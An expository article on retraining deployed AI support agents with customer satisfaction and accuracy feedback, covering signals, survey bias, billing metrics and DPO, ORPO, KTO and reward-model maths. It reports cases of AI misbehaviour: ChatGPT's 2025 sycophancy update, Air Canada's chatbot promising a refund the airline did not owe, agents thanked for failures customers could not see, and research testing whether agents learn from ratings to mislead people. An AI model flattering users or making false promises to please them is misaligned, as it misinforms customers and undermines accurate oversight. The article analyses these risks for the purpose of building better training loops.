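# Retraining deployed AI agents on customer satisfaction and accuracy feedback

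## What a feedback-driven learning loop is

A feedback-driven learning loop is a repeated cycle in which a company deploys an AI agent, collects evidence of how well it serves customers, uses that evidence to change the agent, then tests and releases the new version. Companies run these loops on agents for customer support, shopping, coding and general chat. One cycle can take anywhere from a few hours to months.

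### One refund request, one cycle

A customer who has cancelled a hotel booking asks for a refund in a travel company's support chat. The agent looks up the booking, finds the refund policy and replies that the full amount will arrive within ten days. The customer answers "great, thanks" and taps a thumbs-up button.

The company's software logs the exchange, and a useful log contains much more than the messages. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes the log for an assistant that answers NVIDIA employees' questions. For each reply, the log records the original question, any rewording the assistant made before searching, the search results, the assistant's instructions at the time and how long each component took. An engineer can use these records to tell whether the assistant failed to find the right document or misread it.

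The next step is the rating. The thumbs-up and the thanks are satisfaction signals, which show how the customer felt about the service. An accuracy signal has to come from a human support worker or a checking program that compares the reply with the booking record and the refund policy, and marks whether the company owed the money.

Filtering removes personal details from the rated conversations, drops ratings that contradict the record, and sets aside conversations in which someone was baiting the agent. Engineers then train a new version of the agent on what is left, including the refund exchange and thousands of others. They run the old and new versions on the same test questions and look for regressions, which are questions the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If the new version passes, they release it to a small group of customers first and then to the rest. The next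 customer who asks for a refund talks to an agent trained partly on the first conversation, and that customer's reaction also goes into the log.

### The model, the agent and the reward

A large language model writes the agent's replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform language-related tasks. The model writes a reply one fragment at a time, using its input and the reply so far to calculate which fragment is likely to come next. The result depends on the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint.

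A model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for example by opening a booking or sending a payment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) identifies this ability to act as the important difference from earlier generative AI. An agent that handles refunds can pay out money by mistake, as well as misinform a customer.

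Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on additional data. In the simplest kind, imitation, engineers collect examples of good replies and adjust the model's weights to make it more likely to write similar ones. Reinforcement learning uses scores. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. OpenAI has the model respond to a prompt, rates the responses, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The rating, called the reward, usually combines several things, which OpenAI says include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The balance between these shapes the model's behavior. If customers' thanks count for a lot in the reward, the model becomes more likely to write whatever customers thank it for.

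### What an update can change

Retraining the model is only one way to update an agent. *SIA* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, separates the model's weights from the scaffold (the fixed instructions and code around the model). *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides an agent into model, context (including instructions and memory), tools and architecture. In a support agent, the most important parts are the written instructions, knowledge base, search component, stored memory and weights. A company can change some of these, and reverse the changes, much faster than others.

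The written instructions, usually called the system prompt, are text that the software puts before every conversation. They might tell the agent never to promise a refund before checking the booking. An employee can rewrite them in an evening and undo the change by pasting the old text back. After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage quickly.

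The knowledge base is the store of policies, help articles and past cases that the agent consults when it answers, an arrangement known as retrieval-augmented generation. If the refund window shrinks from thirty days to fourteen, someone corrects one article and the next search can return the new rule. Restoring the old article reverses the change. The slow part is the human work of noticing that the article is wrong and deciding what it should say.

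A search component picks the few documents worth giving to the model. It is generally a separate, smaller trained model, so improving it means labelling documents by whether they answered the question, training on those examples and testing the result. Undoing an update means reinstalling the previous version.

Stored memory consists of notes that an agent keeps about one customer from one conversation to the next. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that could condense a user's remark about a pet into "I have a black cat" and recall it later. The agent updates its memory during the conversation, without an engineer. If someone finds a wrong entry, they can undo the change by deleting it. The error mostly harms the customer the entry is about.

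The weights take the most work to change and are the hardest to correct selectively. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports cutting Airbnb's model update cycle from three months to weeks, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports a cycle of about five hours for the coding tool Cursor. A company can undo such an update by restoring the previous checkpoint. This took OpenAI around 24 hours in April 2025 because its engineers had to keep the service stable during the switch. Restoring the old checkpoint also removes any improvements the update made, and there is no simple way to remove the effect of a single refund conversation from a trained model.

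### Why a fixed agent falls behind

A trained model stays the same while the business using it changes. Airlines add fares, shops alter their return windows, and customers ask about products released after the model's training ended. Shukla and colleagues at NVIDIA write that companies' agents often get worse after release as users' needs and the subject matter change, but that most deployed agents are not updated. NVIDIA sells tools for retraining agents, so these claims need independent evidence.

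In an independent study, *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai and colleagues (2024) built a test that generates questions from each day's news and asks models to forecast the answers. Accuracy fell over time. Giving the models recent articles could raise it, but the downward trend remained. Zhao and colleagues cite the study as a reason for continuous updating and put the loss at more than 20 percentage points within a few years.

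Forecasting the news is harder than quoting a refund policy, so the result applies only loosely to customer support. When a policy changes, the first step is to correct the article that describes it, which requires no retraining. Retraining makes more sense when the problem is how the agent handles requests. For example, NVIDIA's assistant reworded a question about the "RESS planning team" as one about resource planning, when RESS is the company's name for real estate and site services. The search would have gone wrong even if the right document was in the knowledge base.

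Live conversations also provide training material that is hard to get any other way. Companies can pay people to write practice conversations, but Shuster and colleagues argue that this does not scale and that the conversations may not reflect what real users care about.

### Chatbots that learned after release

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding chatbot" that drew new training examples from its own conversations. After each message, the bot estimated how satisfied its partner was. If the estimate was high enough, it kept the partner's message as an example of what a person says at that point in a conversation. If the estimate was low, it apologised, asked what it should have said instead, and kept the answer. The researchers periodically retrained the bot on everything collected so far.

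The team scored the bot on picking the right next line out of twenty. With 20,000 ordinary training examples to start from, the new material raised accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. With 131,000, the gain was only 1.6 points. Feedback helped slightly more when the team retrained the bot halfway through collecting it, probably because the later feedback then addressed mistakes the bot was still making. When the team added the bot's own replies to the training examples, keeping only those that seemed to have pleased the partner, accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%.

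Hancock and colleagues worked with paid participants making small talk, where both sides say similar things, so the bot can learn by copying the human. In customer support, customers and agents say different things, so an agent that copied customers would learn to make requests, such as asking for refunds, instead of responding to them.

Amazon was meanwhile running a loop on a live product, its voice assistant Alexa. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that learned from customers rephrasing requests Alexa had got wrong, such as "play maj and dragons" followed by "play imagine dragons". Using three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers, the system estimated how often each wording led to another and how often each ended in success. When a different wording was more likely to succeed,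 the system substituted it before Alexa interpreted the request. It updated its list of rewordings daily with no human labelling. In live trials, the method cut the rate of faulty results by more than 30% without retraining Alexa's language-understanding models. The team counted a request as successful if the customer neither interrupted Alexa nor gave up after an error.

Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, used inferred satisfaction to produce new training data for the language-understanding component itself. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, described a flaw in the rewording method. Once the system rewrites requests, the reactions it collects are partly reactions to its own rewrites, and a system that doesn't account for this makes more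 mistakes over time.

In August 2022, Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. Visitors could mark any message with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and pick a reason for a dislike. Shuster and colleagues knew that hostile users had goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into abusive posts in 2016. The site collected more than 353,000 conversations, and Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that around 30% of participants had either tried to trip up the bot or sent toxic messages. After the researchers filtered the data and retrained the bot, evaluators rated 94.4% of the new version's responses as good, compared with 85.3% for the original.

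### Who approves a change, and how often changes come

Some loops update periodically, with or without a person approving each change. BlenderBot's training ran in large successive batches, and the model did not change while people were talking to it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in roughly a year, and people decided whether to launch each one after staff had tried it. Alexa's list of rewordings changed every day, and a statistical test removed any rewording that performed worse than the original request. In a loop like Alexa's, software collects and filters the feedback, updates the system and releases the update without a person approving the individual change.

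The more often a company releases new versions of an agent, the less time people have to review each one before approving it. A company that releases several versions a day therefore has to rely more on automatic tests. Releasing twice a year leaves time for review, but much of the feedback the company learns from concerns a version it will soon retire.

The phrase "human in the loop" can refer to different roles. Bengio and colleagues use it for people who review and approve actions before a system carries them out. Firms also use it for people who rate conversations or label documents. A firm can employ dozens of raters and still release updates without anyone's approval, so anyone judging a loop needs to know at which step a person can reject an update.

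### Satisfied customers and correctly served customers

A loop that learns from customers' reactions relies on those reactions to reflect the quality of the service, and they often do. Xu and colleagues had independent judges assess messages from BlenderBot 3's public site. The judges rated 89.7% of the messages that users had liked as good, compared with 82.5% of those left unrated. The difference is real but modest, and the judges still thought about one in ten liked messages was bad.

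Customer satisfaction can differ from accuracy. A customer whose refund request falls outside the policy may be furious at a correct refusal, or content with a warm promise of money the company does not owe. Customers also cannot always check what an agent did in the booking system. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, found that simulated customers thanked an agent for failures they could not see.

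*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a warm promise made by a chatbot. According to the decision, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked a flight the same day. The chatbot's answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out claims after travel.

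If that answer had had a thumbs-up button under it, Moffatt might well have pressed it, and a loop that trained on thumbs-ups would have made the agent more likely to repeat the mistake. Comparing the answer with the linked page would have exposed the error immediately. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative finally admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the company had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

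## What satisfaction and accuracy signals measure

A company can judge a support conversation by seven kinds of signal. Surveys, thumbs or emoji ratings, and the wording of the customer's next message are satisfaction signals. A check against records is an accuracy signal. The customer's later behaviour, support workers' judgments and scores from a language model can be either, depending on what the company counts or asks about.

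| Signal | What it measures | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | The customer's opinion of the whole contact | Minutes to days after the conversation |
| Thumbs or emoji | The customer's reaction to one reply | Seconds |
| Next message | Whether the customer accepts the last reply | Seconds to minutes |
| Behaviour | What the customer does about the problem or product | At once for escalation, days or weeks for repeat contact and returns |
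| Support worker's judgment | Whether the reply meets written criteria | Hours to weeks, depending on the queue |
| Language model's score | The same criteria, judged from the transcript | Seconds to hours |
| Check against records | Whether the reply matches the facts and the action took place | At once for a booking, days for a payment |

The delays matter most when agents are retrained often. An agent updated every few hours will have trained on a sale long before the customer returns the product.

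### Surveys and the customers who don't answer

CSAT comes from a survey after the conversation. Some companies use a transactional Net Promoter Score instead, which asks customers right after the contact how likely they are to recommend the service. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at the bank Nubank.

Most customers don't answer surveys. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (Park, Cha and Rhim, 2018) reports that 16.2% of customers answered at Samsung's live chat service, where they talked to human support workers. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) found 537 ratings from 8,880 support conversations at a consumer-goods firm, or about 6%.

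Suppose 10,000 customers contact a company and 7,000 of them are satisfied. If 10% of the satisfied customers and 20% of the dissatisfied ones answer the survey, the company receives 700 favourable answers and 600 unfavourable ones. Measured CSAT is 700 out of 1,300, or 54%, although 70% of customers are satisfied. Now suppose an update changes how the agent ends difficult conversations, and as a result only 5% of dissatisfied customers answer. The company receives 700 favourable answers and 150 unfavourable ones, so CSAT rises to 82% even though service has not improved. The only visible clue is that the overall response rate drops from 13% to 8.5%.

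*Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) defines non-response bias as the average for everyone minus the average for respondents. This equals the share of people who don't respond multiplied by the difference between their average and the respondents' average. Before the update in the example, 87% of customers don't respond. Of these, 72.4% are satisfied, compared with 53.8% of respondents, so the bias is 0.87 × (72.4 − 53.8), or about 16 percentage points. If nonrespondents were as satisfied as respondents, the bias would be zero at any response rate. For this reason, the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) treats a low response rate as creating only the potential for bias.

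Both studies of customer support found that dissatisfied customers answer less often than satisfied ones, the opposite of the example. At Samsung, about 20% of the customers who answered were dissatisfied. A model that the researchers trained on the rated chats classed 54.5% of those who did not answer as dissatisfied. Hong and Potteiger used the language model GPT-4.1 to estimate satisfaction from each transcript on a five-point scale. The estimates averaged 3.62 for customers who gave a rating and 2.91 for those who did not.

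Both results depend on predictions about people who didn't answer the surveys. When three people at Samsung judged 100 unrated chats, they agreed only modestly with the model (a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Hong and Potteiger, who work for the company whose software produced their scores, could check those scores only against customers who had given ratings, most of whom were fairly satisfied. The surveys probably made service at these two firms look better than it was, but how much better is uncertain, and surveys at another company could make service look worse than it is.

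Even if every customer answered honestly, their ratings would reflect more than the outcome. Hong and Potteiger read 44 conversations in which the customer gave a rating at least two points higher than GPT-4.1 had predicted. In 29 of them, the agent had not solved the customer's problem. One customer's order had arrived without a large bag of the product. The agent could only take down the details, and the customer gave the agent five out of five.

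### Thumbs and emoji

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to one reply, so engineers can tell which message pleased or annoyed the customer, but usually not why. A thumbs-down might be about the tone, the wait or the refund policy itself.

Few people use feedback buttons. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google and found thumbs ratings on 0.6% of turns. In a hospital system studied in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026), 1.6% of users gave explicit feedback. Love reactions, an emoji signal at Meta, are also rare.

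Users also choose whether to click. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude, warns against comparing rates in this group with rates in general use, but treats changes over time as informative. They are informative only while the same sorts of people keep clicking, because a change in who responds can produce a trend by itself, as the survey example shows.

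Thumbs ratings can also conflict with what users do. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a tool that comments on research papers and lets users mark each comment as resolved. Over thirteen weeks, users resolved 41% of the comments they had disliked and 24% of those they had liked. Perhaps users disliked many correct comments but acted on them anyway. They may also have marked comments as resolved just to clear away ones they didn't want. The second explanation probably accounts for a good part of the difference, since a language model attributed 71% of the dislikes to false alarms, nitpicks and unreasonable requests for detail.

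### The customer's next message

Customers who ignore the buttons often react in words. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of each message that followed a reply. They found a reaction in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating. The reaction was negative in about 7% of turns and positive in 1%, so the method mostly finds complaints. The model's labels matched those of human readers in 75% of the cases checked (85% for negative messages and 69% for positive ones). It often misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so the team had to separate them from the developer's own words.

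Feedback is much more common under a broader definition. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, also counted rephrased requests, corrections and requests for clarification, none of which need emotional wording. By this definition, more than half of users' later messages in longer chats contained feedback, and praise was rare.

Some of this feedback would be harmful to learn from. Liu and colleagues found users praising a chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. Other feedback applies only to the person giving it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They had a language model sort complaints from real chats, and it classified only 47.9% as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question.

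### What customers do afterwards

Escalation, where a conversation passes to a human support worker, is the quickest behavioural signal, and a company can record it for every conversation. Many companies track the self-service rate, the share of requests that customers settle without a human. Gupta and colleagues describe a trade-off between this rate and satisfaction. If the agent passes hard cases and frustrated customers to support workers, its satisfaction score rises because it keeps the easy cases, but its self-service rate falls. A company therefore needs to report both numbers.

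Repeat contact takes longer to appear. A customer who writes again about the same refund probably didn't get it. The lack of a second message is harder to interpret, because the customer may have received the money, given up or phoned instead. The company also has to work out whether a second contact is about the same problem.

For a shopping agent, a purchase shows that a recommendation persuaded the customer. A return weeks later can show that the recommendation was poor, although people also return things for reasons the agent couldn't have known. Continued use of the product is another weak sign. Among the Google developers, those who wrote more positively in one month were slightly more likely to use the assistant in the next (a correlation of 0.15, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

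Companies can also record how people read. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked the mouse movements and webcam-recorded gaze of paid participants as they compared replies from two chatbots. A model given only the text predicted the preferred reply 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Participants were asking about subjects they didn't know well, so their preferences are weak evidence of which reply was correct.

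### How Intercom counts a resolution

Intercom sells a support agent called Fin to other businesses and charges them US$0.99 for each conversation Fin resolves. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer says that the answer helped. In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves without giving feedback or being escalated to a human. Intercom regards confirmed resolutions as more valuable but charges the same price for both.

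An assumed resolution can mean that the customer got what they needed or that they gave up. Under Intercom's billing rules, set out by Sher in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a frustrated customer who leaves after an answer counts as an assumed resolution, and the business pays. If the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge, even in a later billing period. Intercom also doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and escalates, or if Fin's last message was a clarifying question that the customer ignored.

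Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) puts Fin's average resolution rate at 67%. The figure combines resolutions that customers confirmed with ones they did not, so it is not the share of customers who said Fin had helped. In the same announcement, Intercom extended its charges to "outcomes", which include cases where Fin does part of the work and then hands over to a human as the business has instructed.

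Because Intercom charges per resolution, misreading a message can cost the business or Intercom money. If Fin mistakes a complaint for thanks, it may stop helping the customer, and the business pays for a problem that wasn't solved. If it mistakes thanks for a complaint, it keeps working on a problem it has already solved, and Intercom may lose the fee. For a business with 100,000 conversations a month, a change of one percentage point in the resolution rate changes the monthly bill by $990.

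A large language model originally made these decisions. Intercom then trained a much smaller and cheaper model to do three tasks:

- decide whether the customer's message contains positive feedback, negative feedback or none;
- detect a follow-up question or additional information;
- detect whether the customer has ended the conversation.

The small model's input is only the agent's last turn and the customer's reply. "Yeah thx" is positive feedback when it follows instructions for cancelling a subscription. "No, thanks. That's all" in reply to an offer of more help ends the conversation but contains no feedback.

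Intercom trained the classifier on about 900,000 English-language interactions labelled by the large model. On new examples, the classifier agreed with the large model about the type of feedback 96.5% of the time. This measures how well the classifier copied the large model, including its mistakes. Intercom then had a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, label 5,000 examples independently. By Claude's labels, about a quarter of the messages that the classifier marked as negative were not negative, and it missed about a quarter of the negative messages. The large model did about as badly. Both were better at recognising positive feedback.

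Claude can make mistakes too, but the test shows that 96.5% agreement can be far from 96.5% accuracy. Intercom also found cases where the small model did better than the large one it copied. When Fin asked a customer for more details and the customer replied "Ok", the large model recorded positive feedback, while the small one correctly recorded none. Even a perfect classifier would measure only what the customer thought of the answer.

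### Judgments by support workers and language models

A support worker who reviews conversations can apply criteria that customers don't know about, such as whether the agent followed the refund policy. Reviews take time, so companies usually check a sample. Different reviewers can reach similar verdicts if the criteria are clear. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), three people scored 200 simulated complaint conversations for the fairness of the process, the outcome and the agent's treatment of the customer. Their scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.83. But reviewers can agree and still be wrong if they see only the transcript, which may not show whether a promised refund arrived.

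A language model can apply the same criteria to every conversation and can be very good at checking one text against another. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a model judge with human annotators on 522 support cases. Both judged whether a summary covered the customer's issue, recorded what the support side had promised, and was true to the conversation. The model came closer than the annotators to an expert auditor's answers on almost every measure and worked about 15 times faster.

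Feelings are often harder to score automatically than objective criteria. In *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), automated scores agreed with human ratings 76–92% of the time on objective criteria and about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of support chats at Alibaba, reports 87% agreement on customer sentiment, so the result depends on the data and the scale. Some of the errors at Alibaba came from incomplete logs. When a screenshot or reply was missing, the model marked the support worker as passive, while human experts could infer the effort that the log didn't show.

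Model judges can also overrate agents that are polite but don't finish the task. Hong and Potteiger found 39 conversations that GPT-4.1 had rated at least two points higher than the customer did. In 23 of them, the agent was fluent and courteous but left the customer's task partly undone. One customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg pack, and the agent kept offering general guidance. GPT-4.1 predicted a rating of four, but the customer gave a one. Gupta and colleagues list other known biases, including that model judges favor longer answers and their own writing. Nubank requires human raters to reach a minimum level of agreement with one another before it trusts an automated judge on the same criteria.

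### Checks against records

The most direct accuracy signal depends on a record of what the agent did. Nubank logs the inputs, outputs and errors of every tool call, and instructs its agents to confirm an action only after the tool reports success. With such a log, a program can check a statement such as "I have sent your refund" against the payment system's response. It can do this for every conversation in which the agent used a tool, even if the customer thanked the agent for a task that had failed.

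Many conversations have no suitable record to check against. Only 983 of Hong and Potteiger's 8,880 conversations had a link to a case file with details such as the issue and its resolution. Troubleshooting advice is especially hard to check because the result is in the customer's home.

Records can also be misleading. A record of a successful payment shows that the money went out, but confirming that the company owed it takes a separate check against the policy. If the policy article is out of date, that check will approve wrong answers and reject right ones. A record may also show that the agent correctly completed a task the customer never asked for.

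### How much a model can learn from users' reactions

Liu and colleagues tested whether training on feedback from real chats improves a model. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite replies that had drawn complaints, once given the complaint and once given only the original question. They also had it rewrite randomly chosen replies. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the rewrites and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly simple two-part questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users.

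Training on the rewrites that used complaints raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.09 to 6.68 with one collection of chats and to 6.86 with another, but lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 24.5 and 23.4. Training on the random rewrites, which used no feedback, raised its WildBench score to almost 29. Mistral improved on both tests with the complaint-based rewrites, but it too scored higher on WildBench with the random ones. Most of the benefit on hard requests therefore seems to have come from copying a stronger model. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which is unhelpful when the request is already precise.

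They also tried a method closer to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which made praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely. Vicuna's MT-Bench score hardly changed, and its WildBench score fell.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such tests undervalue feedback. They had a large and a small model revise 1,000 replies that had drawn complaints in real chats, with and without seeing the complaint. The large model dealt with the complaint in 70% of cases without seeing it and 89% after seeing it, and the small model in 26% and 53%. The researchers then took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a language model to judge which revision was better. The judge chose the one that fixed the problem in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one, and tended to favour improvements in style.

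Language models also score MT-Bench and WildBench, so the same bias might explain part of the earlier result. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues did no training, and their test on real chats favours feedback because a reply counts as fixed if it deals with the complaint, which only one of the two revisers had read. Human checkers also agreed poorly with the automated scoring of these fixes (a kappa of 0.24). The paper's title overstates the result, since the large model fixed most of the problems unaided.

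Their evidence is stronger for replies in which they had planted an error, because they knew the right answer and human agreement with the scoring was high (0.81). Feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. In a smaller test, they varied how detailed the feedback was. Telling the models only that something was wrong, much as a thumbs-down does, raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points for the large model and 10.3 for the small one. Explaining how to fix the error raised it by about 9 and 32 points, respectively. The explanations in this test were always correct, which a company can't expect from its customers. Even so, a comment box beside the thumbs-down button could make the signal much more useful.

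## From feedback to an updated agent

Before retraining an agent, a company's engineers must turn raw conversations into training examples. They remove personal data, drop unreliable labels, work out which turn caused the outcome and format the data for their training method. They then train a new checkpoint, mixing in older examples so that the agent keeps its earlier skills.

### Preparing the conversations

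Engineers first remove personal data, because a trained model can reproduce text from its training examples. Software usually replaces names, card numbers and booking codes with placeholders. Removing only obvious identifiers is not enough. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that built a tool for finding names and phone numbers in customer data, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which together can identify a patient.

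Engineers then drop ratings that contradict the records, such as a thumbs-up for a refund that the payment system rejected. Some messages are harder to sort because they contain several kinds of feedback. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a language model to split such messages into parts. In their example, a user corrects a fact, points to a length limit, suggests a kitchen analogy and requests an unrelated poem. Every good answer to the original question needs the right fact and length, so the model should learn these as default behaviour. The analogy suits some situations, and the poem has no bearing on the original answer.

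Li and colleagues train two adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an unchanged model. One learns corrections that always apply, and the other learns when a reply needs an optional refinement. A support agent needs the same distinction. "You quoted the wrong fare" should affect future answers about that fare, but "keep it short, I'm driving" should not make every answer short.

### Finding the turn that caused the outcome

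Suppose an agent misreads a booking on its second turn, writes eight polite messages based on the mistake and gets a thumbs-down. If training penalises the whole conversation, it also makes the agent less likely to be polite. Working out which turns led to a good or bad rating is called the credit assignment problem. Engineers can give every turn the same credit and hope that the errors average out, but this takes thousands of conversations.

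Records of an agent's actions can help identify which ones led to a failure or success. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested a simulated bank support agent that wrote itself a lesson after each conversation. In one version of the test, software compared the agent's actions after a failure with the correct sequence, so the agent could see where it had gone wrong. After a success, the software listed every action that had changed an account, because the agent might otherwise have credited the last one. When a support worker later resolves a case, a company can compare the agent's actions with the worker's in the same way.

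A customer's correction is easier to trace to a specific reply because it usually concerns the previous one. But "that's not what I asked" on turn five may refer to a misunderstanding on turn one.

### Fine-tuning on successful conversations

Engineers can train the agent to imitate replies from conversations that passed an accuracy check. For each fragment of a reply, the loss (the number that training is meant to lower) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that fragment. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and raising it to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.11. Engineers calculate the loss only on the agent's words, so the model does not learn to write like a customer.

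This method suits a company that has good examples of a task the agent can't yet do. The agent learns nothing from failed conversations, though, and it copies any mistakes in the successful ones.

Corrected replies are often better training examples than replies that customers merely accepted. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Tencent Cloud's code-completion tool on the code that programmers finally left in their files. When the tool makes a suggestion, the software records the text on either side of the cursor. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the software collects the code that now sits between those two passages. A language model trims this to the short piece the programmer needed then, and further checks remove unsuitable examples. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

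In customer support, the equivalent is a draft that a support worker edits before sending. Unlike a thumbs-down, the edited version gives the model an answer to copy. Its quality depends on how carefully the worker checks the draft, since a busy person may fix the tone and miss a wrong date.

### Learning from pairs and single ratings

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better and one worse. A reviewer can choose between two drafts, or engineers can pair a support worker's edited reply with the agent's original. DPO also needs a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the agent from before training. For each answer, the software divides the probability under the model in training by the probability under the reference and takes the natural logarithm. The loss for one pair is:

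loss = −ln σ(β × (log-ratio of better answer − log-ratio of worse answer))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. The setting β (beta) controls how closely the model stays to the reference, and larger values keep it closer.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the policy doesn't allow. The better answer is a clear refusal, and the worse one is a warm promise. Partway through training, the refusal has a log-ratio of +2, so the model is about 7.4 times as likely to write it as the reference is. The promise has a log-ratio of −3, which makes it about one-twentieth as likely. With β at 0.1:

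- the difference is 2 − (−3) = 5, and multiplying by β gives 0.5;
- σ(0.5) is about 0.62;
- the loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.47.

Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69, so the model has improved by this measure. If the pair came from a customer who preferred the promise, the labels would be swapped and the same model would have a loss of 0.97. Training would then push it towards promising the refund.

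The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also give a loss of 0.47, even though the model has become less likely to write either answer. Engineers therefore need to check that the better answer is becoming more likely.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) uses the same kind of pairs without a reference model. Its loss is the imitation loss on the better answer plus a weighted penalty. The penalty depends on each answer's odds, p / (1 − p), where p is the answer's average probability per fragment. If p is 0.6 for the better answer and 0.4 for the worse one, the odds are 1.5 and 0.67. Their ratio is 2.25, so the penalty before weighting is −ln σ(ln 2.25), or about 0.37. ORPO needs less memory than DPO and trains the agent on the task and the preference in one run, but it has no reference model to limit how far the agent changes. Airbnb uses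 ORPO in its support loop.

Live customers seldom produce pairs, because each receives one reply. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) works with single replies marked good or bad. It compares a reply's log-ratio with a baseline, an estimate of how far the model has moved on average from the reference. Training pushes the log-ratio above the baseline for a thumbs-up and below it for a thumbs-down. With β at 0.1, a log-ratio of 2 and a baseline of 0, the loss is 0.45 if the customer liked the reply and 0.55 if the customer disliked it. Engineers can weight the two labels differently when one is much more common.

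KTO is the natural choice for a company with many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but few comparisons between responses. It also makes it easy to train an agent on mistakes in customers' ratings, and researchers have used repeated rounds of KTO to test whether an agent can learn from ratings to mislead people.

### Reward models and reinforcement learning

A reward model lets a company score replies that no customer has rated. Engineers usually train it on comparisons, modeling the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B as σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is the logistic function. The agent then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

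The reward model's scores are most reliable for replies similar to those it trained on. During reinforcement learning, the agent can drift towards strange replies that the reward model overrates. A Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty limits this by lowering the reward as the agent moves away from its starting model. The adjusted reward for a reply is its score minus β times the log-ratio, which is the log of the reply's probability under the current agent divided by its probability under the starting model. With β at 0.1, an unusual reply with a score of 3.0 and a log-ratio of 10 gets an adjusted reward of 2.0. A more ordinary reply with a score of 2.5 and a log-ratio of 1 gets 2.4, so training favours it.

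The penalty discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones. If the starting model already flatters customers, the penalty helps to preserve the flattery.

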